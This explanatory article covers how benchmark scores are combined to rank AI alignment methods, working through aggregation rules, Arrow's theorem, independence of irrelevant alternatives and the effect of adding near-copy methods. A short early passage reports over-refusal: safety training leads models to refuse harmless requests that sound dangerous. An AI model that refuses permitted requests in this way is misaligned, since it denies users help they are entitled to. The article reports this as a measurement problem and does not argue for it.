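# Benchmark aggregation and which alignment method appears best

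## From a table of test scores to a claim that one method is best

Benchmark aggregation is the practice of combining a system's scores on several tests into one overall result, usually to rank it against competitors. In AI alignment and safety research, the competitors are often training methods rather than finished products. Researchers apply a different method to each of several copies of one model, test the copies for harmlessness, helpfulness and other qualities, and name the method with the best overall result. The ranking depends partly on the methods and partly on the researchers' decisions about how to put unlike scores on a common scale, which formula to combine them with, and which other methods to include in the comparison. Elections pose much the same problem, since they must combine many voters' rankings into one result, and social choice theory has studied that problem since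 the eighteenth century. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) apply the comparison directly in *Beyond Arrow*, treating metrics or tests as the voters and models as the candidates.

### Methods and their aims

A language model fresh from its first training can only carry on a text. "A base model does not answer you. It continues you", as *What Broke & Why* (2026) has it. An alignment method, in the broad sense used here, is any procedure that moves such a model, or an image generator, towards behaviour that people want and away from behaviour that they don't. The main families are these:

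- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good example answers.
- Preference optimisation learns from pairs of answers of which a judge liked one better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does so with a single loss function, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. The reward may come from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from a program that checks, say, whether a sum is right.
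- Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private records or hazardous knowledge, from a model that has already absorbed it.
- Concept erasure edits an image generator so that it stops producing, for example, nudity or gore, even when a prompt asks for it.

Sources classify alignment methods differently. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts RLHF as a kind of preference fine-tuning, while Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, classifies PPO, the algorithm RLHF traditionally uses, as online reinforcement learning. DPO alone has many variants, and Li trained 20 versions, including the original. SimPO drops the frozen copy of the model and corrects for answer length; KTO needs only good-or-bad labels on single answers; ORPO adds the preference loss to supervised fine-tuning.

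Methods should not be scored only on their intended aim, because a single aim is too easy to satisfy. A model that refuses every request is harmless, and a model that produces gibberish has forgotten everything, including its private data. Milder versions of this problem appear in real results. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 94.4% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests before any safety training, 81.6% after supervised fine-tuning for safety, and 88.8% after the paper's own method. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), this happens because models often become safer by learning to refuse a broader range of requests, including harmless ones that share words with harmful ones.

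Researchers score methods on several goals at once. For unlearning, *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) has two goals, which are to remove the influence of the "forget set" and to keep the model useful on unrelated tasks. For image generators, *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi et al., 2025) scores safety, adherence to the prompt, image quality, and robustness, meaning whether the safety survives later fine-tuning on harmless images.

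When alignment methods are tested on several aims, the leading method tends to change from one aim to the next. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) applied PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO to the same fine-tuned copy of LLaMA-7B and had a much larger model judge most of the results. DPO and KTO led on factual accuracy, PPO and DPO led on safety, and PPO best balanced brevity with proactivity (whether a model that refuses a harmful request also offers a decent alternative). To call one of the four best, a reader has to decide how to combine these results.

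### The score table

A score table has one row for each method and one column for each test or criterion. The score of method $i$ on test $t$ is $s_{it}$, and there are $n$ methods and $m$ tests. An aggregation rule turns the table into one overall ranking. The method pool consists of the methods in the rows and any baselines, which are simple or untreated systems that the researchers include for comparison.

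Each score in the table is typically already an average over the questions in a test, and sometimes it combines several measures. For example, the safety score of Janiak and colleagues combines the rate at which a model answers harmful questions, the rate at which it refuses harmless ones, and a separate harmlessness judgement.

Columns also differ in whether higher or lower scores are better. Higher is better for accuracy, but lower is better for attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. If a table mixes the two, one of them has to be reversed before the scores are combined. Alam and colleagues subtract the percentage of harmful images from 100% and call the result safety. *Beyond Arrow* flips the sign. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, lower is better for both columns, refusals and attack success, so it averages them as they are and the lowest average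 is best.

Some aggregation rules are sensitive to how lower-is-better scores are converted to higher-is-better ones. Suppose two methods have attack success rates of 2% and 1%. Subtracting them from 100 gives 98 and 99, which are almost equal. Taking reciprocals gives 0.5 and 1, a twofold difference. A rule that uses only which method did better on each test gives the same ranking either way, but a rule that averages scores may not.

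### Seven rules on one invented table

Suppose three methods took two tests, both with scores from 0 to 100 and both with higher as better. The numbers are invented.

| Method | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 0 |

D is clearly the worst. A scores ten points higher than B on test 1 but ten points lower on test 2.

The raw mean adds a method's scores and divides by the number of tests:

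$$\text{mean}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t} s_{it}$$

A and B both get 70, and D gets 35.

The min-max mean first rescales each column, so that the worst score in the method pool becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, and then averages:

$$\text{minmax}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t} \frac{s_{it} - \min_j s_{jt}}{\max_j s_{jt} - \min_j s_{jt}}$$

Any such rescaling is called normalisation, and the two scores it maps to 0 and 1 are its reference points. On test 1 the reference points are 70 and 90, so A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. On test 2 they are 0 and 60, so A scores 0.833 and B scores 1. A therefore has the higher average, 0.917 to 0.75. This happens because the pool spans only 20 points on test 1, so A's ten-point lead there becomes half the scale, while B's ten-point lead on test 2, where the pool spans 60 points, becomes a sixth of it.

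*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) applies two other averages to published leaderboards. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the $m$-th root:

$$\text{geo}_i = \Big(\prod_{t} s_{it}\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here ratios count instead of differences. A beats B on test 1 by a factor of 1.125 and loses on test 2 by a factor of 1.2, so B comes first, 69.3 to 67.1. The harmonic mean divides the number of tests by the sum of the reciprocals:

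$$\text{harm}_i = \frac{m}{\sum_{t} 1/s_{it}}$$

The harmonic mean gives even more weight to the lowest score, and B's lead grows, with 68.6 against 64.3. It is undefined for D, because the formula would divide by D's score of zero. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which combines memorisation, privacy and utility this way, replaces any score below $10^{-12}$ with that number, so the total for a method like D is practically zero. The harmonic mean is meant to keep a strong result on one aim from masking a collapse on another. In the table of Alam and colleagues, for example, EraseDiff scores 0.988 for safety, 0.593 for prompt adherence, 0.050 for quality and 0.726 for robustness in the general setting. Its plain average would be 0.589, but its harmonic mean is 0.166.

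The harmonic mean keeps a good result from hiding a bad one only when higher scores are better. Error rates of 1% and 90%, where lower is better, have a harmonic mean of only about 2%.

The remaining three rules throw away the sizes of the scores and keep only the order within each column. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, call rules of this sort ordinal and all others cardinal. The Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a method one point for each rival that it beats on each test:

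$$\text{Borda}_i = \sum_{t} \#\{\,j : s_{it} > s_{jt}\,\}$$

A beats two rivals on test 1 and one on test 2; B does the reverse. Both have 3 points, and D has none.

The mean win rate turns those points into an average share of rivals beaten:

$$\text{win}_i = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{t} \#\{\,j : s_{it} > s_{jt}\,\}$$

A and B each get 0.75. Mean win rate is the Borda count divided by a constant, so without ties the two rules always give the same ranking. Conventions for handling ties vary. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, counts a tie as half a win and proves that, with this convention, ranking methods by mean win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average rank.

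Pairwise majority takes two methods at a time and asks which is ahead on more tests:

$$A \text{ above } B \iff \#\{\,t : s_{At} > s_{Bt}\,\} > \#\{\,t : s_{Bt} > s_{At}\,\}$$

A and B are each ahead once, so they tie, and both rank above D. With three or more methods, this rule can produce a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Such cycles are one example of the limits on ranking rules in general that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950.

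| Rule | A | B | D | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 70 | 70 | 35 | tie |
| Min-max mean | 0.917 | 0.75 | 0 | A |
| Geometric mean | 67.1 | 69.3 | 0 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 64.3 | 68.6 | 0 | B |
| Borda count | 3 | 3 | 0 | tie |
| Mean win rate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | tie |
| Pairwise majority | level with B, above D | level with A, above D | below both | tie |

None of these results contains an error, and all seven come from the same six numbers.

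### The scale, the rule and the method pool

Three separate choices stand behind that spread of answers, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The scales of two tests determine how much a gap on one counts relative to a gap on the other. If test 2 were recorded as a fraction (0.5, 0.6 and 0), the raw mean would put A clearly first, 45.25 to 40.3, because test 2 would hardly count. Safety tables do mix scales that differ this much. After innocent fine-tuning, the EraseDiff model in the study by Alam and colleagues improved by 0.111 on CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and by 217 on Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of image quality. Averaging those two columns without rescaling them would make no sense. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, give a toy table of six tasks, with scores from 10 to 15 on one and from 0.01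 to 0.03 on another. Adding up the scores orders the three systems A, B, C, but adding up their ranks reverses that order.

Normalisation puts test scores on a common scale, but it can also make small differences count as much as large ones. In Li's experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, five methods differed by up to 19.3 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder test, which is 27 problems out of 5,000. In a raw mean, GSM8K would almost entirely determine the ranking. Min-max scores and rank points would both give the 27-problem gap on MATH as much weight as the 19-point gap on GSM8K. The order of the methods is also quite different on the two tests, with SimPO last of the five on GSM8K and second on MATH. The MATH differences deserve weight if they are real and competition mathematics matters, but if they are mostly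 noise, normalisation has magnified that noise.

Even when differences in scale aren't a problem, the rule for combining scores is still a choice. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) kept the published scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, unchanged and re-ranked the 30 entries with several voting rules. The human baseline rose by as many as 13 places, to second. The rule mainly determines whether a high score on one aim can make up for a low score on another, which is a question of values at least as much as statistics.

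The choice of methods to compare matters because some rules score each method relative to the others. If D is removed from the invented table, the scores of A and B become the reference points on both tests. Each method then gets one 1 and one 0, so A's win under the min-max mean becomes a tie, even though neither method's test scores have changed. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues recount that the maintainers of HELM, a widely used suite of language-model tests, first adopted the mean win rate because the tests use different metrics, which makes a plain average hard to defend. In 2025 the maintainers switched to mean scores for their newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison.

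If A had scored higher than B on both tests (and above zero), all seven rules would place A above B on any sensible scale, whatever other methods were in the table. "A is better than B" would then be a fact about the two methods, at least on those tests. When each method wins on at least one test, as in the comparison by Janiak and colleagues, the ranking can depend on the scale, the rule and the other methods included. Dorna and colleagues evaluated eight unlearning methods on ten metrics and concluded that SimNPO "performs the best", noting limitations in their ranking procedure in the same sentence. When a paper concludes that method A is best, how much of that conclusion is due to A, and how much to these choices?

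## Independence of irrelevant alternatives and Arrow's theorem

An aggregation rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) if its ranking of methods A and B depends only on how the tests rank those two. "A is better than B" is then a statement about A and B alone. Pairwise majority satisfies IIA but can produce a cycle. Arrow proved that, with three or more methods, any rule based on the tests' rankings must give up either IIA or another property that a benchmark could hardly do without, such as a ranking without cycles.

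Arrow wrote about voters ranking policies or candidates. In a score table, the tests act as the voters and the methods as the candidates. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats whole tasks as the voters. *Beyond Arrow*, by Gordienko and colleagues, mostly uses the metrics within a single test, such as accuracy and speed, but the mathematics is the same.

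### A majority cycle in real scores

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The HELM suite records how often a model answers them correctly, how long it takes and how long its answers are. Gordienko and colleagues print these values for three models on the subject Formal Logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
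| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher values are better for accuracy, and lower values are better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model wins one comparison by two metrics to one and loses another by the same margin, so pairwise majority does not identify a best model. These models are long out of date, but any three methods whose scores follow this pattern will produce the same cycle.

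The same team searched the other subjects and found cycles in 51 of the 57. Cycles were easy to find in a large pool, because a subject counted if any three models cycled on any one of 20 possible trios of metrics. Most small comparisons didn't contain one. In a separate run over 83 fixed sets of three to nine models, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, falling to 80.8% when the metrics were one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

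Pairwise majority ignores the size of each difference, which may seem to explain the cycle. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 here by 0.08 seconds and about a sixth of a byte, while GPT-4 leads by 25 percentage points of accuracy. A rule that took account of these gaps would surely rank GPT-4 higher. Whether it can do so without further assumptions is less obvious and depends on exactly what Arrow proved.

### Arrow's conditions and why they conflict

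The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form. In benchmark terms they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings, one ranking per test.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if A beats B on every test, A ranks above B overall.
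- Non-dictatorship: there is no single test such that A ranks above B overall whenever A beats B on that test.
- IIA: if two score tables contain the same methods, and every test ranks A and B the same way in both, then A and B stand in the same overall order in both.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three methods. Pairwise majority fails social ordering, and the Borda count fails independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ranking methods by one headline test fails non-dictatorship, because that test alone determines the ranking, but satisfies the other four conditions.

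The proof turns on the same pattern as the Formal Logic table. Call a group of tests decisive if a method that beats another on every test in the group always ranks above it overall. By weak Pareto, all the tests together are decisive. Now take any decisive group with at least two tests and split it into two parts, G and H. Call the remaining tests, if there are any, K. Because the domain is unrestricted, the rule has to cope with this case:

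| Tests | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| G | A, B, C |
| H | B, C, A |
| K | C, A, B |

B beats C on every test in G and H, so B ranks above C overall. If A also ranks above C, the overall ranking agrees only with the tests in G, since no others put A ahead of C. If A does not rank above C, then B must rank above A, and only the tests in H put B ahead of A. In either case, one part of the group determines the order of some pair of methods against the results of every other test.

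So far this covers one pair in one table. By IIA, the same part must prevail in every table where the tests split the same way on that pair. The result also extends to other pairs. Suppose G prevails for A over C, and let D be another method. Suppose also that the tests in G rank A first, then C, then D, while all the other tests rank C first and A and D in either order. The aggregate ranking puts A above C because G prevails, and C above D by weak Pareto, so it puts A above D however the other tests rank those two. Similar steps cover every pair, so G is decisive. Any decisive group of two or more tests therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the argument leads to a single decisive test, which is a dictator.

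### A fixed pool and a changing one

Arrow's IIA requires that, in a fixed pool of methods, the order of A and B stay the same when only other methods' scores change. People often use the same name for a different requirement, that the order of A and B stay the same when a method joins or leaves the pool. We call this second requirement stability here.

Arrow encouraged the confusion by illustrating his condition with a candidate who dies after the vote. *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives* (Blin, 1976) objects that "the issue is not the absence or presence of certain alternatives" but which changes in the voters' preferences may alter the result. Blin credits a 1973 paper by P. Ray with sorting out how Arrow's condition relates to similarly named ones in economics and psychology.

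The Borda count gives each method one point for every rival it beats on a test, then adds the points across tests. It fails both demands in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapted here to three tests and four methods.

| Case | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D | 7 | 8 |
| C and D improve on test 1 | A, C, D, B | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D | 7 | 6 |
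| C and D leave the pool | A, B | B, A | B, A | 1 | 2 |

In every row, A beats B on test 1 and loses to B on the other two tests. Between the first row and the second, only the scores of C and D change, yet A overtakes B, which violates IIA. Between the second row and the third, no scores change, but B moves back ahead of A, which is a failure of stability. In practice, the first kind of change happens when a researcher retunes a rival method, and the second when a researcher adds or drops a baseline.

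If a rule uses only the tests' rankings and applies to pools of any size, stability implies IIA. Suppose such a rule is stable. If we remove every method except A and B, one at a time, the order of A and B never changes, and at the end it can depend only on how each test ranks those two. The original order must therefore have depended only on that too, so the rule satisfies IIA. This means that any such rule that violates IIA in some table is also unstable in some table. But IIA does not guarantee stability. A leaderboard that ranks its entries by test 1 when it has fewer than ten, and by test 2 when it has ten or more, satisfies IIA at every size, yet adding the tenth entry could reverse A and B.

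Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, points out that under the Borda count, a candidate whom every voter ranks last has no effect on the others. Adding a method therefore has the same effect as moving it up from last place on every test. This does not hold for the min-max mean. In the previous section's invented table, D was last on both tests, but removing it still turned A's win into a tie.

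Benchmark researchers do not always distinguish the two. Zhang and Hardt state IIA for any two lists of models, which covers both. Rofin and colleagues measured stability and called it IIA. They started with two random systems from a leaderboard, added the others one by one, and counted how often an addition changed the order. On GLUE, over 50 runs, the average count was zero for the raw mean, about 8 for the Borda count and just under 3 for the Copeland rule, which ranks a system by the number of systems it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. A majority between two systems never changes when a third is added, so all the instability under Copeland comes from turning the pairwise results into a ranking without cycles.

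### Why numerical scores do not escape the theorem by themselves

The raw mean's perfect record suggests that using numerical scores, rather than the rankings Arrow allowed, could avoid his impossibility result. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to voters who assign numbers to the alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one important finding was that numbers avoid the impossibility only if they are also comparable between voters.

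The reasoning can be followed step by step. With scores available, the natural version of IIA is that the overall order of A and B may depend on A's scores and B's scores, and on nobody else's. Now suppose that the zero and the unit of each test are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Then replacing every score $s_{it}$ on test $t$ by

$$a_t\, s_{it} + b_t, \qquad a_t > 0$$

with separate constants for each test, changes nothing of substance, and the ranking has to stay the same. Take any two tables, with scores $s$ and $s'$, in which A beats B on exactly the same tests. For each of those tests, choose

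$$a_t = \frac{s'_{At} - s'_{Bt}}{s_{At} - s_{Bt}}, \qquad b_t = s'_{At} - a_t\, s_{At}$$

The fraction is positive because A's lead has the same sign in both tables. The same formula works where B is ahead, and where the two tie in both tables, adding a constant is enough. The rescaling turns A's and B's scores in one table into their scores in the other, so the rule must rank A and B the same way in both, however different the gaps were. The ranking of A and B can therefore depend only on their order on each test, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

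The raw mean gets out of this by assuming more. It puts A above B when

$$\sum_t (s_{At} - s_{Bt}) > 0$$

The zeros cancel in the subtraction, but the units do not, so the rule takes for granted that one unit on one test is worth one unit on another. The Formal Logic scores show how much rests on that. Take accuracy, subtract time and length, and vary only the units:

| Units | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | First |
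|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent, seconds, bytes | 63.34 | 46.68 | 38.59 | GPT-4 |
| Fraction, milliseconds, bytes | −490.52 | −321.51 | −410.60 | Qwen1.5 |
| Fraction, seconds, bits | −9.20 | −15.83 | −8.01 | GPT-3.5 |

The cycle has gone in every row, and each model comes first once.

Adding scores in different units, such as bytes and seconds, makes no sense. Averaging can also mislead when every test reports the percentage of correct answers. Zhang and Hardt note that a point may be easier to gain on one test than on another, in which case the average gives more credit for progress on the easier test. Still, comparability is a more reasonable assumption for benchmarks than Arrow thought it was for people. A company that knows how many extra refusals it would accept for one fewer harmful answer in a hundred can state that exchange rate and average accordingly. The raw mean then satisfies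 both the version of IIA for scores and stability, but the exchange rate cannot be derived from the table of scores.

Grading all criteria on a shared scale can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Suppose a judge grades every method from 1 to 5 on each of an odd number of criteria, and a 4 for safety means as much as a 4 for helpfulness. Ranking the methods by their median grade then satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, without assuming anything about the distance between a 3 and a 4. However, if the thresholds for the grades differ between criteria, a closely related impossibility result applies.

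The min-max mean avoids both assumptions because changing a test's zero or unit does not change it. But it scales each test by the range of scores in the pool, so the order of A and B depends on which other methods the pool includes.

### Whether a benchmark should satisfy IIA

It is surprising, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, how little anyone has written to justify IIA. For benchmarks the case can go like this:

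1. To rank A above B is to claim that A did better than B on these tests, all things considered.
2. A claim of that kind should change only if A's results, B's results, the tests or their weights change.
3. Another method's results are none of these things.
4. So another method's results should not affect the order of A and B.

There is also a practical argument for independence. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet complained that the Borda count was easy to manipulate, because a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. Borda is said to have replied that his method was only for honest men. Theorems from the 1970s support Condorcet's complaint, and Blin considers them the strongest reason for requiring independence. Benchmark tests cannot misreport a ranking, but the people who draw up the table choose the baselines and have favourites, often their own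 method. Without independence, their choice of baselines can affect the result even if no score changes.

The second premise is the weak point. Knowing that A scored 60 and B scored 55 does not tell a reader whether five points is a lot. It probably is if twenty other methods all scored between 57 and 58, but probably not if their scores are spread evenly from 10 to 90. On this view, the other methods' results belong in the comparison because they are evidence about the test. The political scientist Gerry Mackie made a similar complaint about elections, that IIA excludes information about candidates who were on the ballot and so were relevant in any ordinary sense.

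Maskin gives the objection a precise form. Suppose that a voter's preference strengths for A, B and C are unknown, and that beforehand nothing distinguishes the three, so that any three values $r > t > s$ are equally likely to fall to them in any order. If C takes the middle value, the gap between A and B is $r - s$. If C takes the highest or the lowest value, the gap is only $t - s$ or $r - t$. On average, then, the gap is larger when C lies in between:

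$$E\big[\,|u_A - u_B| \;\big|\; C \text{ between}\,\big] > E\big[\,|u_A - u_B| \;\big|\; C \text{ not between}\,\big]$$

A ranking alone therefore carries some information about strength, and IIA rules out using it. Maskin proposes a weaker condition, modified IIA, under which the order of A and B may depend on how each voter ranks them and on how many alternatives each voter places between them. The Borda count satisfies it. If $k_t$ methods lie between A and B on test $t$, with no ties, the better of the two gets $k_t + 1$ more points there than the other, so adding a method can change the point difference between A and B only on tests where it ranks between them.

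Modified IIA singles out the Borda count only when combined with other conditions. Maskin proves that Borda is the only continuous rule that satisfies modified IIA, unrestricted domain, equal treatment of voters and of candidates, a consistency condition for merging groups of voters, and the condition that rising in someone's ranking never hurts a candidate and always breaks a tie. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three candidates that satisfy modified IIA, treat all voters equally and all candidates equally, and never penalise a candidate for rising, but are far from Borda.

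The argument was made for elections, where nobody can observe how strongly a voter feels. For alignment methods, a score table shows the size of every gap. The Borda count discards each gap and then estimates it from the number of methods in between, which is sensible only if the score units mean little. The argument also assumes that nothing distinguishes the alternatives beforehand, which is doubtful here because a pool of methods is not a random draw. It may contain six variants of one algorithm, which will tend to score alike and fall into the same gap together, and each will add to the Borda estimate as if it were separate evidence. So a reader can learn something about how hard a test is from the other methods, but how much depends on who picked them. Under Borda, the resulting reversals are common enough to matter. Gordienko and colleagues found them in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects when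 they added one model to a pool of 15.

### Disagreement between tests, and patterns that tame it

If every test ranked the methods identically, weak Pareto would settle every pair and no other method could interfere. The trouble starts when tests disagree. Zhang and Hardt set out to measure how much trouble a given amount of disagreement brings. Their index of diversity, in the notation used here, is

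$$W = 1 - \frac{12 \sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2 (n^3 - n)}$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of method $i$'s ranks over the $m$ tests and $\bar R$ is the average of those sums. It is 0 when all tests agree and close to 1 when their rankings look random.

They measured sensitivity in two ways. For eleven benchmarks that rank by mean win rate, they kept the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for those whose addition most changed the order of that top fifth. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they calculated the effect of replacing part of each test's answer key with random answers. This keeps the models in the same order on the test but narrows the gaps between their scores, so it is an example of the rescaling in Sen's argument.

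More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. When sensitivity was measured by the share of pairs that changed order, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for the averaged benchmarks and 0.61 for those based on win rates. When it was measured by the largest move by any single model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.50. The Open LLM Leaderboard (diversity 0.82) could have 54% of its pairs reversed, compared with 11% for GLUE (diversity 0.16).

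These are worst cases, and some of them are extreme. The main results for averaged benchmarks allow noise to replace 99% or more of a test's labels. When at least half the labels had to be kept, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%, though some model still moved 45% of the length of the table. On over half of the win-rate benchmarks, added models could shift a model in the top fifth by at least half the length of that group. But seven of the eleven benchmarks contain only 26 models, so the top fifth is about five models and half its length is two places. The direction of the finding is easier to trust than its size. The finding is still awkward for alignment research, because researchers add a test of over-refusal to a test of harmlessness in the hope that the two will disagree.

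Arrow's theorem requires a rule that can handle every possible combination of rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues argue that this demand is unfair because real metrics are too regular. The economist Duncan Black described one regular pattern, single-peaked rankings, in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the methods can be placed along a line so that each test ranks one method highest and, on either side of it, ranks methods lower the further away they are. Black proved that pairwise majority then always gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters (here, tests) is odd. Pairwise majority also satisfies IIA, so all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain can hold together.

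A quick check for three methods is whether one of them is never last, since that method can go in the middle of the line. On Formal Logic, GPT-3.5 is last for accuracy, GPT-4 for time and Qwen1.5 for length, so none of them can go there. On another MMLU subject, Human Aging, the team compared two versions of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. A different model came first on each metric, but the older GPT-4 was never last, and it beat each of the others on two of the three metrics.

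To see how common the pattern is, they combined the 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 resulting settings (41%). Four of the six metrics inflate this total because they count correct answers in nearly identical ways. When a set contained only these metrics, the pattern held in 411 of 415 settings, compared with 1,015 of 3,071 when it included time or length. Breaking ties at random lowered the overall share from 41% to 30%. On OpenML, they compared seven classifiers across 80 datasets by accuracy and two running times, and the rankings were not single-peaked on any dataset.

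A consistent ranking is still possible when the check fails, because the pattern is sufficient but not necessary. Forty of the OpenML datasets had a consistent majority ranking anyway, and on 61 of the OpenML datasets one classifier beat every other, which is enough to name a best method even if the methods below it form a cycle.

The philosopher Susan Hurley made a more radical objection to the requirement of unrestricted domain. She argued that a person can change how they rank given alternatives but a criterion's ranking of them is fixed, so there is no point in asking what a rule would do if that ranking were different. Someone choosing a rule for one finished table could accept this, but the maintainers of a leaderboard cannot, because they have to choose a rule before they know what the next method will score.

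Black's result also needs the number of tests to be odd, and many safety comparisons have two columns. Suppose one test ranks three methods C, A, B and the other ranks them B, C, A. These rankings are single-peaked, with C in the middle of the line. A ties with B, and B ties with C, yet C beats A on both tests. With two columns, say harmlessness and helpfulness, pairwise majority can separate two methods only if one is better on one test and no worse on the other.

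## Rank points, win rates and the effect of adding another method

Adding a third method can change the order of two others under the Borda count and the mean win rate, because neither rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A short calculation gives the size and direction of the change.

### Three ways to write one ranking

With $n$ methods and $m$ tests, the mean win rate is the Borda count divided by $m(n-1)$, so without ties the two give the same order. Ranking by average place gives that order too. A method in place $r$ on a test beats the $n-r$ methods below it, so if $r_{it}$ is the place of method $i$ on test $t$, and $\bar r_i$ is its average place, then

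$$\text{Borda}_i = \sum_t (n - r_{it}) = m\,(n - \bar r_i)$$

Points are whole numbers and easy to follow, so most of the examples below use points.

Borda points and mean win rates can rank models differently when scores are missing, because HELM's version of the mean win rate averages only over the tests for which a model has scores. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three tests and a second model with 0.8 on all of them. The second model leads by 0.8 to 0.6. If the first model's score on the third test is left out, its mean rises to 0.9 and it takes the lead. Its Borda points would stay the same, since it had none on that test.

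### How a newcomer moves the gap

Let method C join a table that contains A and B. A gains a point on each test where it beats C, and so does B. The change in A's lead over B is therefore

$$\#\{t : s_{At} > s_{Ct}\} - \#\{t : s_{Bt} > s_{Ct}\}$$

On a test where C beats both, neither gains anything. Where C loses to both, each gains a point and the gap stays the same. What remains is

$$\#\{t : s_{At} > s_{Ct} > s_{Bt}\} - \#\{t : s_{Bt} > s_{Ct} > s_{At}\}$$

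Adding method C changes the gap in rank points between A and B only on tests where C ranks between them. On each of those tests, the higher-ranked of the two gets one extra point.

Take five tests. A beats B on the first two, and B beats A on the other three, so B leads 3 to 2. Now C joins, between A and B on A's two tests and last on the rest:

| Tests | Order before | Order after | Points for A after | Points for B after |
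|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, B | A, C, B | 2 each | 0 each |
| 3, 4 and 5 | B, A | B, A, C | 1 each | 2 each |
| Total | B leads 3 to 2 | A leads 7 to 6 | 7 | 6 |

Adding C raises A's mean win rate from 0.4 to 0.7 and leaves B's at 0.6, so A moves ahead of B even though B still beats A on three of the five tests. C loses to A on every test, so no one choosing by these tests would prefer C to A.

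The formula also shows how large a lead must be to survive the addition of a method. If B leads A by $d$ points and A beats B on $p$ tests, one added method can reduce the lead by at most $p$ points, and $k$ added methods by at most $kp$. B therefore stays ahead of A after any single addition if $d > p$. In the example, $d$ was 1 and $p$ was 2. If a paper reports mean win rates, multiplying the difference between them by $m(n-1)$ gives $d$. Adding enough methods can overturn any lead unless B beats A on every test.

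### Near-copies and weak baselines

C's results in the example are exactly those of a slightly worse copy of A, which would take the place just below A on every test. Other near-copies have different effects on the same five tests:

| Newcomer | A | B | Newcomer | Ahead, of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | – | B |
| Slightly worse than A on every test | 7 | 6 | 2 | A |
| Slightly better than A on every test | 2 | 6 | 7 | B |
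| Slightly worse than B on every test | 4 | 8 | 3 | B |
| Slightly better than B on every test | 4 | 3 | 8 | A |

Adding a worse copy of a method improves the original's standing against its rivals, because the copy also beats those rivals wherever the original does. Adding a better copy weakens the original's standing, but the better copy usually ranks above the original anyway. So a developer who enters three successive versions of a method, each slightly better than the last, helps the newest one most.

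Researchers can produce such copies in good faith. A paper's results table may list the new method in full, then without one of its components, then with less training data. If each reduced version does slightly worse on every test, it adds to the full method's lead over a rival on the tests where the full method was ahead, without adding to the rival's lead on the others. Perlitz and colleagues describe the same pattern in model releases, where companies publish several sizes of one model. These tend to have similar strengths, with the largest best at everything. They also point out that someone could do this on purpose by entering many copies of a model that each make one mistake per scenario, although they do not expect it.

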